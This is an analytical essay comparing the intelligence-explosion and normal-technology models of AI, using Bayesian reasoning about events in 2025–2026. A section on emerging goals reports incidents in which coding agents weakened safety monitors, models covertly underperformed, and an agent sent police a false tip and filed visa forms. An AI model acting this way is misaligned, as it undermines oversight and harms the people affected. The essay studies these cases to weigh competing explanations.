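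The conditional forecasts are another way to distinguish motivated reasoning from a different model. An outsider usually can't tell which is at work, because motivated reasoners can always find a new reason to dismiss an unwelcome event. But Gus wrote in 2023 that a positive METR finding would raise the risk from 0.5% to 5%, and Yael's forecasts from the same year imply that the lack of one would lower it from 22.9% to 19.4%. If the question resolves and either of them doesn't update as their forecasts imply, they will have to explain what their 2023 model left out.

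## How both sides read the events of 2025 and 2026

Gus and Yael wrote down in 2023 how a METR finding would change their estimates of the risk. *AI 2027* seldom gave conditional probabilities, and neither did Narayanan and Kapoor, but in 2025 both said enough about what they expected for a reader to work out which events should have surprised each side. When these two sides later reacted differently to an event, they may have been weighting the same possibilities differently, using models with different variables, or using the same words to mean different things.

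### A disappointing release

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many people who had expected a large improvement. Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange, because they predict slow effects on society even while capabilities improve quickly. They wrote the following month that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change how many people accept their view.

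In Bayesian terms, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the quality of a new AI model a likelihood ratio near 1. If a disappointing release has a 30% chance under both accounts of AI, a successful one has a 70% chance under both, so neither result changes the odds. Anyone who says that a breakthrough wouldn't count against normal technology therefore has to accept that a failure wouldn't support it, as Narayanan and Kapoor did.

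Narayanan and Kapoor found some support for their view in signs that AI companies were reluctantly accepting the need to build products and help people adopt them. OpenAI released GPT-5 with an automatic switcher that chose a model for each request, which greatly increased the use of "thinking" models. It was also sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they worked with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. This is weak evidence, because a company that expected superintelligence in three years would still need customers until then.

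Capability matters more to the *AI 2027* team, because the loop they describe starts only when AI can do the coding. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Slower progress than predicted gave them reason to expect the takeoff later, but not to change their account of what would happen once it began.

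The two camps differed over GPT-5 mainly because their models use different variables. The date when AI can automate its own research is central to one model and barely appears in the other.

### Faster progress than almost anyone forecast

By October 2026 the disappointment looked premature. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

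| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
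| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters and still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

These results refute a common reason for dismissing the intelligence explosion, that AI progress was about to stall. They are less useful for choosing between the two models, because *AI 2027* had predicted even faster progress on most measures and Narayanan and Kapoor had never predicted a stall.

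How much the results should change someone's view depends on what they meant by normal technology. The hypothesis combines two versions, one in which capabilities advance quickly while society changes slowly, and another in which capabilities slow down too. Suppose progress this fast had a 60% chance under the explosion model, 60% under the first version of normal technology, and 10% under the second. Someone who gave the two versions equal weight would have expected such progress with a 35% chance under normal technology as a whole, so the results favour the explosion model by 1.7 to 1. For someone who gave the first version 90% of the weight, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.

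Narayanan and Kapoor are close to the second person. A reader who joined them because GPT-5 seemed to show that AI was stalling is closer to the first, and should have moved somewhat towards the explosion model. These two supporters of the normal technology view differ in their weights.

A capability gain can also make later evidence more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor expect their claims about non-technical barriers to be tested much more severely once AI agents are capable enough to transform various fields. While AI was weak, both models predicted little economic change, so seeing little change favoured neither. The normal technology view will gain real support if hospitals still work much as they did after very capable AI has been available for years, and will lose support if they reorganise around it within a year or two.

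### AI that does AI research

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. They had recently come across more unsolved research problems than they expected, and suspected that AI researchers might be worse than other scientists at finding new paradigms.

A year later, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hoped to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. It cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many bottlenecks. It also said that people still set the priorities and judged the results.

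In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) looked at where its coding agents remained weak. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the increases may not reflect capability alone.

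In September, Anthropic published a chart dividing its research work by level of automation. The company estimated that Claude had led 26% of the work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The highest level of automation still accounted for 0% of the work.

Narayanan replied that the chart didn't imply an intelligence explosion was close, because handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an explosion are all different things. Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report of a study with a similar finding, in which the time people needed to review the extra code absorbed the gains.

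Narayanan adds that science has a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers produce more while their fields advance more slowly. If every AI company relies on similar models, their ideas may also become more alike. Narayanan thinks it is probably too early to tell whether this will hurt them.

The AI Futures Project drew the opposite conclusion from some of the same figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and a guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

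Before this, even the forecaster among them with the earliest prediction gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. All of them now think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The starting estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, that range implies that AI contributed a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times. A contribution at the low end would be much less surprising.

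Lifland and colleagues' model predicted this poorly. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. They have looked for the mistake without reaching firm conclusions. For one of their new forecasts, they keep the old model and discard every simulated future that doesn't match the 1.7-times speed-up. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. This is ordinary conditioning, but it can't repair a model with the wrong structure, and a result this improbable is a reason to suspect the structure. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These dates are fairly close together, but several of the extrapolations use overlapping data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

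### What counts as self-improvement?

Whether Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong in 2025 depends partly on what "recursive self-improvement" means. EconoTimes describes it as AI helping to speed up the development of later AI systems. By that definition, it was well under way in 2026, and their "nowhere close" was a bad forecast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already spoken of a "larval version" of it in 2025, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

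Narayanan uses "full" self-improvement to mean a closed loop that runs without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly uses "full" for systems that can build their own successors. OpenAI said in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. By this stricter definition, the 2025 forecast could still prove right or wrong.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* falls between the two camps. It predicts a year or more of rapid progress now that AI is a superhuman coding assistant, but does not accept that models will keep accelerating progress by themselves.

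Even after people settle the definition, they still disagree about which variables matter. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the rising lines on Anthropic's chart and forecast a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan looks at the same lines and expects no sudden change, even if AI comes to do every task that people can specify. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential to a job but hard to write down.

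The arrival of Lifland and colleagues' superhuman researcher might not settle this. They define it roughly as the point where a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. A company could reach that point and still do much better with both. When OpenAI asked its staff a related question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the coding agents. An answer of 100% would nearly meet that definition, yet people could still be the bottleneck. To test Narayanan's claim, a company would have to compare AI working alone with AI working alongside people.

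Narayanan's position has also changed in one respect. The 2025 guide applied its framework even to "hypothetical developments such as self-improvement". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) instead calls the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it, and says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

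In September Narayanan went further on safety, arguing that the human bottleneck in AI research is useful because it gives people chances to oversee the work, and that full self-improvement could break down that control. Narayanan therefore thinks regulators should target full self-improvement ahead of computing power or superintelligence, while still denying that self-improvement would necessarily produce superintelligence. But if self-improvement could end human control, it is a crux for the risk even in the normal technology model.

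### How fast are people adopting AI?

The two sides disagree about how fast AI is being adopted now, as well as about 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they completely disagreed with the view of AI's supporters that it was spreading at an unprecedented speed. They added that each side seemed to become more certain as more evidence came out.

Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "adoption". Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Netflix or Instagram. They object that Netflix began with a small catalogue and a paid subscription, and that Instagram was of little use until a user's friends had joined. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise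 their work.

They make a similar point about medicine. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% used it to help with a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

Even so, they think the feeling of sudden change has a real cause. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell and websites multiplied. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, even if they usually don't.

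Newer data show adoption moving faster. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied OpenAI's Codex, an agent that can carry out long tasks on a computer. The data cover people inside and outside OpenAI, where several of the researchers work.

| What the measure covers | Finding | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Active use | Codex users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026 | How small the starting number was |
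| Harder work | The share of individual users who gave Codex a task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold | Whether Codex did the task well |
| New ways of working | More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week | People who don't use Codex |
| Share of all work | AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, against a typical forecast of 4% | How much time it saved |
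| The whole economy | No large effect on output or employment by October 2026 | Benefits that take longer to appear |

The first three rows come from Johnston and colleagues and the last two from Todd. Use was almost universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven elsewhere. This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's model, which implies heavy use in an organisation with expert users and few outside constraints. It fits equally well with Alexander's argument that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace.

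Revenue is harder for the normal technology view to explain. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Capabilities had advanced more slowly than the scenario predicted. If barriers to adoption were stronger than *AI 2027* assumed, revenue should have fallen short by more than capabilities did. A defender could answer that much of the money may come from software companies, where adoption is easiest, and that buying a tool is an early step towards reorganising around it. That is reasonable, but such a large underestimate should still reduce confidence that early adoption is slow.

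The lack of large economic effects supports the normal technology view less than it might appear to, because the explosion model also predicted no large effects by 2026. In that model, the decisive changes happen first inside AI companies. Todd, who thought in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, also expected most of the economy to carry on as usual for a while. The two models' predictions about economic statistics will differ only after AI companies have automated their research.

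The two sides disagree first about what "adoption" means and second about which variables matter. They could settle the first question by reporting users, hours and changed workflows separately, but they would still disagree about whether slow adoption by hospitals and factories limits what happens inside an AI company.

### Emerging goals or engineering faults?

AI agents misbehaved in some alarming ways in 2026. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in an incident report that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In November OpenAI also reported covert underperformance, in which a model does worse work than it could without disclosing this. AI Forecast Ledger summarises an Anthropic report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use, which included giving Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitting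 incomplete visa applications on a real government website.

Both models predicted that AI systems would misbehave. In the explosion model, misbehaviour could come from goals that nobody intended the AI to acquire, while in the normal technology model it comes from faults that organisations have to find and fix.

Some incidents bear on this dispute more than others. An agent that submits a visa form because it can't tell a test from a real website looks confused, and a better test environment might stop it. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet. Weakened safeguards are a bigger problem for the normal technology view because it relies on those defences. Covert underperformance is a similar problem, since an organisation that checks an agent's work has to know what the agent could have done.

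After the incidents, Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Narayanan argued in September that greater capability needn't make AI less safe, as long as people had enough points of oversight and invested adequately in control. Because this condition makes safety depend on what companies do, incidents like these can be warnings about poor investment without being evidence against the claim that control is possible.

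A supporter of normal technology can also point out that people found these problems and responded to them, much as nuclear engineers contain a breakdown. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's safety and alignment work grew 77% between January and September. A supporter of the explosion model can reply that the published incidents include only the misbehaviour somebody noticed.

That reply is sound, but if misbehaviour is evidence of hidden goals, then good behaviour has to be at least slight evidence against them, because a person can't expect both results to raise the same probability. Someone who regards good behaviour as concealment should estimate how common concealment would be, and then accept whatever reassurance the good behaviour still provides.

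The camps mostly disagree here about likelihoods, as Carol and Dan did. More incidents of the same kind won't do much to settle the disagreement, but details about each one might. An agent with a stable unintended goal should try another route when people block the first, and should pursue the same end in different settings. A fault should stay fairly local, and fixing it should usually end the behaviour. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of finding a new route after a block if it has an unintended goal, and a 20% chance if it merely has a fault. Each independent case in which it found one would then favour the goal explanation by 3 to 1, and each case in which it stopped would favour the fault explanation by 2 to 1.

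### The prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion, and a contest could test this directly. AI's progress in mathematics doesn't refute the prediction, because they think heavy computation can add little to what a good team of forecasters already learns from the data with simple tools.

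Todd's scoring raises some doubt about how good such teams are. Superforecasters have the best records on geopolitical questions, but they predicted AI progress about as badly as the general public, and AI experts did better. On that subject, at least, the superforecasters' error was far from the smallest possible. But Todd compared people only with other people, and on AI progress rather than elections, so an AI might do better, but the result doesn't show that one can.

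A direct test could need hundreds of questions. If an AI's Brier score is better than a team's by 0.01 on average, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the test would need 400 independent questions for the advantage to reach two standard errors. National elections are too rare for that, and a single polling error can affect many of them at once. The prediction also sets no threshold for "meaningfully", so the sides would have to agree on one before they saw any scores.

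The evidence on persuasion is even less direct. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that widely predicted harms such as AI manipulating elections had not happened. That suggests mass persuasion is hard, but the harm done by flattering chatbots suggests a system can lead people to act against their interests even if nobody designed it to. Neither observation compares AI with a trained human persuader, so neither confirms or refutes the prediction.

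In a proper contest, a clear win for AI could be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose the chance that AI will clearly beat the best teams by the end of 2027 is 50% under the explosion model and 5% under the normal technology model. A clear win would then favour the explosion model by 10 to 1, while no clear win would favour the normal technology model by only 1.9 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor took a real risk with this prediction, and they would deserve some credit if it held up for several years.

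### Could either side ever be wrong?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists could reasonably protect a theory from some of its failures. *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science* (Hartmann, 2024) explains that Lakatos judged whole research programmes, which are sequences of related theories. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters won't give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they can change when something goes wrong.

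Protecting a research programme from criticism has its dangers. Lakatos called a change progressive if it led researchers to a more interesting problem than the one they had started with. In a degenerating programme, they end up solving only problems they created themselves. He warned that such a programme can survive almost any criticism because its researchers are too busy to notice how far they have moved from the original question.

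The core of the normal technology view is that a long causal chain separates AI's capabilities from its effects, and that many of the limits lie outside AI. The claim that self-improvement was nowhere close belongs to the belt. A calculation with invented numbers shows when it is reasonable to revise the belt rather than the core. Suppose someone thinks the core is 80% likely to be true and, independently, that self-improvement is 60% likely to be far off. They then learn that AI is sharply speeding up AI research. They had given this a 5% chance if self-improvement was far off, whether or not the core was true. If self-improvement was not far off, they had given it a 50% chance if the core was true and 70% if it was false.

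After the news, the probability that self-improvement is far off falls from 60% to 12%, but the probability of the core falls only from 80% to 75%. The person can therefore legitimately abandon the first claim and keep the second. The five-point drop still matters, because ten independent failures of the same strength would bring the core down to about 17%. Someone who revised the belt after each failure but never lowered the probability of the core would still be at 80%.

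Narayanan and Kapoor's response to GPT-5 was consistent with these rules, because they didn't claim support from a kind of evidence that couldn't have counted against them. An event neither supports nor undermines a view that makes no distinctive prediction about it. The same rule applies to adoption. They treated the low daily use of "thinking" models as support for their thesis, so rapid growth in the use of agents has to count against it to some degree. Making an exception for self-improvement also limits the evidence they can claim. If the framework applies only until a discontinuity occurs, its success before then is no evidence about whether one will occur, unless the rival model predicted one by the same date.

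The explosion model has a core and a belt too. Its core is that AI research done by AI will lead quickly to superintelligence. Its dates, which have moved often, are part of the belt. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model moved its forecast for the automation of coding several years later. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models had continued a fast trend in the length of tasks AI could complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) made only small changes in August, and the large shift came in November.

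Revising a forecast's dates is not in itself a sign of degeneration. Kokotajlo and colleagues had said that they would update in both directions, as a coherent forecaster should. The revisions would be suspicious if a reader could predict their direction, or if each one put the explosion beyond any test. The November forecast can be tested, since it said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive within about 14 months.

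The forecast makes an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown, which its authors also urge. If companies slow down somewhat and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, each camp will be able to explain this in its own way. The exception is reasonable, but unless someone specifies beforehand how large a slowdown would count, no result will be able to count against the forecast. Even if a superhuman researcher arrived on time, the intelligence explosion model would remain untested until people saw what followed. If progress then continued for years at an ordinary pace, that model would have failed even though the forecast date was correct.

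## Putting both models in one space, and deciding when that fails

Building a superhuman AI researcher would settle only part of the dispute. It would show that AI can do AI research, but not whether the systems it builds could get past the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor locate outside AI, in organisations, laws and safeguards. People who treat both questions as open can combine the possible answers into a common refinement, a finer partition in which each side's hypotheses are groups of cells.

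### Four possible futures

We call the research feedback strong if AI's contribution to AI research keeps progress accelerating. The limits fail if a very capable system can get around the people and institutions meant to constrain it. We assume that an AI catastrophe requires both strong feedback and failed limits. This leaves out deliberate misuse, which would need its own cells.

Hana leans towards the intelligence explosion model. She puts the chance of strong feedback at 70% and the chance that the limits fail at 50%. Ivo leans towards the normal technology model and puts those chances at 20% and 2%. Both treat the two questions as independent. All the numbers are invented.

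| Future | Hana | Ivo |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback, limits fail (catastrophe) | 35% | 0.4% |
| Strong feedback, limits hold | 35% | 19.6% |
| Weak feedback, limits fail | 15% | 1.6% |
| Weak feedback, limits hold | 15% | 78.4% |

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) contains a similar chart. One axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the bottlenecks downstream of AI's capabilities. People who expect superintelligence to eliminate those bottlenecks go in a corner labelled technological determinism. Hana and Ivo's table sorts futures rather than people's attitudes, so someone who takes both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously still has to decide how probable each row is.

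### What news about research can change

Hana and Ivo now learn that AI is substantially speeding up AI research. They agree that this was 80% likely if the feedback is strong and 20% likely if it is weak, a likelihood ratio of 4. Hana's probability of strong feedback rises from 70% to 90%, and Ivo's from 20% to 50%. Her estimate of the risk rises from 35% to 45%, and his from 0.4% to 1%.

| | Hana's odds | Ivo's odds | Hana's rise in log odds | Ivo's rise in log odds |
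|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback | 2.3 → 9.3 | 0.25 → 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Limits fail | 1 → 1 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 0.54 → 0.82 | 0.004 → 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The two move identically on the separate questions but by different amounts on catastrophe. An observer who asked only about catastrophe might conclude that they had read the news differently. Hana's log odds on catastrophe rise less because more than half of her safe futures also have strong feedback, so she thought the news fairly likely even without a catastrophe.

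Hana's original estimate of the risk is 87.5 times Ivo's. Their views on research contribute a factor of 3.5 (0.7/0.2), and their views on limits a factor of 25 (0.5/0.02). The news cuts the research factor to 1.8 and leaves the limits factor unchanged. Even proof that the feedback is strong would leave their estimates at 50% and 2%. After the news, proof that the limits will hold would take both estimates to zero, and proof that the limits will fail would take them to 90% and 50%. Hana and Ivo should therefore look for evidence about limits.

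Some of that evidence concerns how easily skill at AI research carries over to other work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some participants found it self-evident that an AI able to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others thought it would first need costly data and adaptation in each new field. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and how far simulations and automated laboratories can replace slow trial and error. The less AI depends on real-world data and experiments, the less time institutions would have to respond. A more direct test of safeguards would be to let increasingly capable systems try to get around a company's own controls and see whether they succeed more often.

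The two questions may not be independent, though. If the AI Futures Project is right, strong feedback would weaken the limits. Suppose Hana divides strong feedback equally into a moderate version, where the limits have a 20% chance of failing, and an extreme version, where they have an 80% chance, so her average is still 50%. If the news is 65% likely under the moderate version and 95% likely under the extreme one, it makes the extreme version more likely, and her estimate of the risk rises to 50% instead of 45%. Ivo thinks the limits have a 2% chance of failing however strong the feedback is, so he still ends at 1%. In this case, Hana and Ivo also need evidence on whether greater capability weakens the limits.

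### Five steps for diagnosing a disagreement

Hana and Ivo had an easy task because they agreed on the questions and on the likelihoods. People who don't can work towards that position:

1. List specific hypotheses, and keep dividing them until both sides can say what each one predicts.
2. Ask each side how probable an observation would be if the other side's model were true, and check that the other side accepts the answer.
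3. When news arrives, compare how far each side's log odds move on each question.
4. Look for observations to which the models give clearly different probabilities.
5. Classify whatever disagreement remains.

Williams begins such a list by dividing the superintelligence outlook into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterward. Toner and colleagues describe four ways the automation of research could go. The table's last column adds an invented likelihood for the news that Hana and Ivo received.

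| Account of AI research | What happens | Likelihood of the news |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain speeds up the next, and people's involvement drops towards zero | 0.8 |
| Fizzle | Automation increases, but its gains are too small to keep compounding | 0.25 |
| Amdahl's law | AI automates some activities, and the others hold back the rest | 0.05 |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very rapid, but it keeps requiring new kinds of human work | 0.6 |

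If strong feedback means the explosion account, weak feedback is a composite hypothesis covering the other three. Weights of 20% on fizzle, 60% on Amdahl's law and 20% on the expanding pie would give Ivo's 20% likelihood for the news. Someone who put 80% on the expanding pie and 10% on each of the other two would get 51%, so the same news would favour strong feedback by only 1.6 to 1.

Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, making a share p of the work s times as fast makes the whole 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the other parts would produce only a small overall speed-up. The size of the overall speed-up depends on how much of the work the bottlenecks make up. Speeding up half the work a hundredfold makes the whole about 2 times as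 fast, while speeding up 90% makes it about 9 times as fast, and 99% about 50 times.

Asking for likelihoods in advance makes it harder to explain away a surprise. Toner and colleagues found that both camps had assumptions that let them do this. When AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress can take it as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame the software connecting the AI to the computer. If the second person also says how soon better software should fix the problem, their explanation can be tested.

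Both the explosion and expanding-pie accounts allow fast progress, so observing it does little to distinguish them. They differ over whether researchers will keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, which is why Toner and colleagues propose tracking the tasks people perform in AI research.

| What the two sides find | What they disagree about | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| They share likelihoods and move equally in log odds | Priors | More shared evidence |
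| They share likelihoods only for the specific hypotheses | Weights within a broad hypothesis | Evidence about which specific version is true |
| They differ even on the specific hypotheses | How causes produce evidence | A test of the disputed causal link |
| One side can't give a likelihood | A missing or unclear hypothesis | A description or definition |
| They share probabilities but favour different policies | Values or costs | A debate about the trade-off |

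### What happened when the two camps tried

The CSET workshop included Kapoor, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought together Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland and drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

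The statement defines strong AGI roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides broadly expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, which explains why the search failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They don't expect this, because they think building strong AGI would require feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace.

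Both sides thought it possible that AI would outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They disagreed about what high scores would mean. The *AI 2027* team regards some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor measure of how well AI can do the real job. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues give one reason to doubt benchmarks, which is that developers can train on any task precise enough to be included in one.

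Some of the common ground lasted only a year. In the statement, everyone said strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. In November 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved to much earlier dates, while Kapoor and Narayanan still expected people and institutions to set the pace. A new search for near-term disagreements would probably find some.

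The joint statement promised metrics for telling the two futures apart. Workshop participants had already agreed on a list of indicators worth tracking. Toner and colleagues mark three as especially valuable and feasible: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. All three are mainly about research feedback, which accounts for the smaller part of Hana and Ivo's disagreement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, including tests of how well oversight systems work, which would give Hana and Ivo more evidence about the limits.

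Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the research question more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 of AI credits and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but these reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their credits. A second AI model, tested on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

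Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their known position could have influenced the study, and they want to include people who disagree with them in future ones. Suppose Hana and Ivo agreed that such a failure had a 40% chance if the feedback is strong and an 80% chance if it is weak. The failure would then lower Hana's estimate from 45% to 41% and Ivo's from 1% to 0.7%. Their views on limits would still contribute a factor of 25 to the difference between their estimates.

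### Averaging the models

Someone who can't choose between Hana and Ivo might average their forecasts. The standard method is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's forecast by the probability that the model is true, given the data. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that those weights depend on each model's marginal likelihood and prior probability.

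Before the news, equal weights on Hana's and Ivo's models give a risk of 17.7%. A weight of 10% on Hana's gives 3.9%, and a weight of 1% gives 0.75%. Hana and Ivo's dispute about the risk is now about the weight, which is another prior. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), averaging software typically defaults to a non-informative prior over the models. That default is convenient, but it isn't evidence that Hana and Ivo are equally likely to be right.

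Averaging the two models also links questions that each person kept separate. Hana gave the news about research a 62% chance and Ivo gave it 32%, so the news raises the weight on Hana's model from 50% to 66%. The average probability that the limits will fail then rises from 26% to 34%, although both people thought the news had nothing to do with limits. This makes sense if being right about research is a sign of good judgement about institutions. Otherwise, averaging their answers to each question separately would be better.

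Both models may also be false. The statisticians Bernardo and Smith distinguish three situations. In the closed case, the true model is among the candidates, though nobody knows which it is. In the complete case, a true model exists but is too unwieldy to use. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) describes the open case as one where a true model exists but nobody can specify it. AI's effects on society seem closest to the open case.

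When none of the listed models is true, model averaging eventually puts all its weight on whichever is closest to the truth. Suppose one model predicts that AI agents will complete 80% of some type of research task, another predicts 30%, and the true figure is 50%. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, the data favour the 30% model by about 800,000 to 1, so the average forecast is almost exactly 30%. More data would move the forecast even closer to 30%, and so further from the true figure.

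Stacking avoids the problem by choosing the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate. It usually tests each model on observations that were not used to fit it. Here it would put 40% of the weight on the first model and 60% on the second, which gives the correct forecast of 50%. These weights measure how useful each model is in the combination, not how likely it is to be true.

Stacking needs a record of many predictions with known outcomes, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Researchers could use shorter-term forecasts instead, but when the models make similar predictions, as the two camps did in 2025, the data can't determine the weights. A model could also get a high weight by accurately predicting how AI performs on research tasks and still be wrong about whether the limits will hold.

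### When pairs agree but the group can't

Two people who have ruled out different possibilities can still compare their views on the ones they both consider. If they agree about those, a single prior could have produced both sets of views. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2025) shows that with three people, such agreement does not guarantee a shared prior.

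In one of their examples, three people try to identify a metal.

| | Platinum | Aluminium | Iron | Bismuth | Copper | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| Second person | – | – | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – |
| Third person | 0.3 | – | – | 0.2 | – | 0.5 |

Any two of the three people share only one candidate metal, so if they pooled what they know, they would agree on it. But no single prior could produce all three sets of views, because it would have to make iron more probable than platinum, bismuth more probable than iron, and platinum more probable than bismuth.

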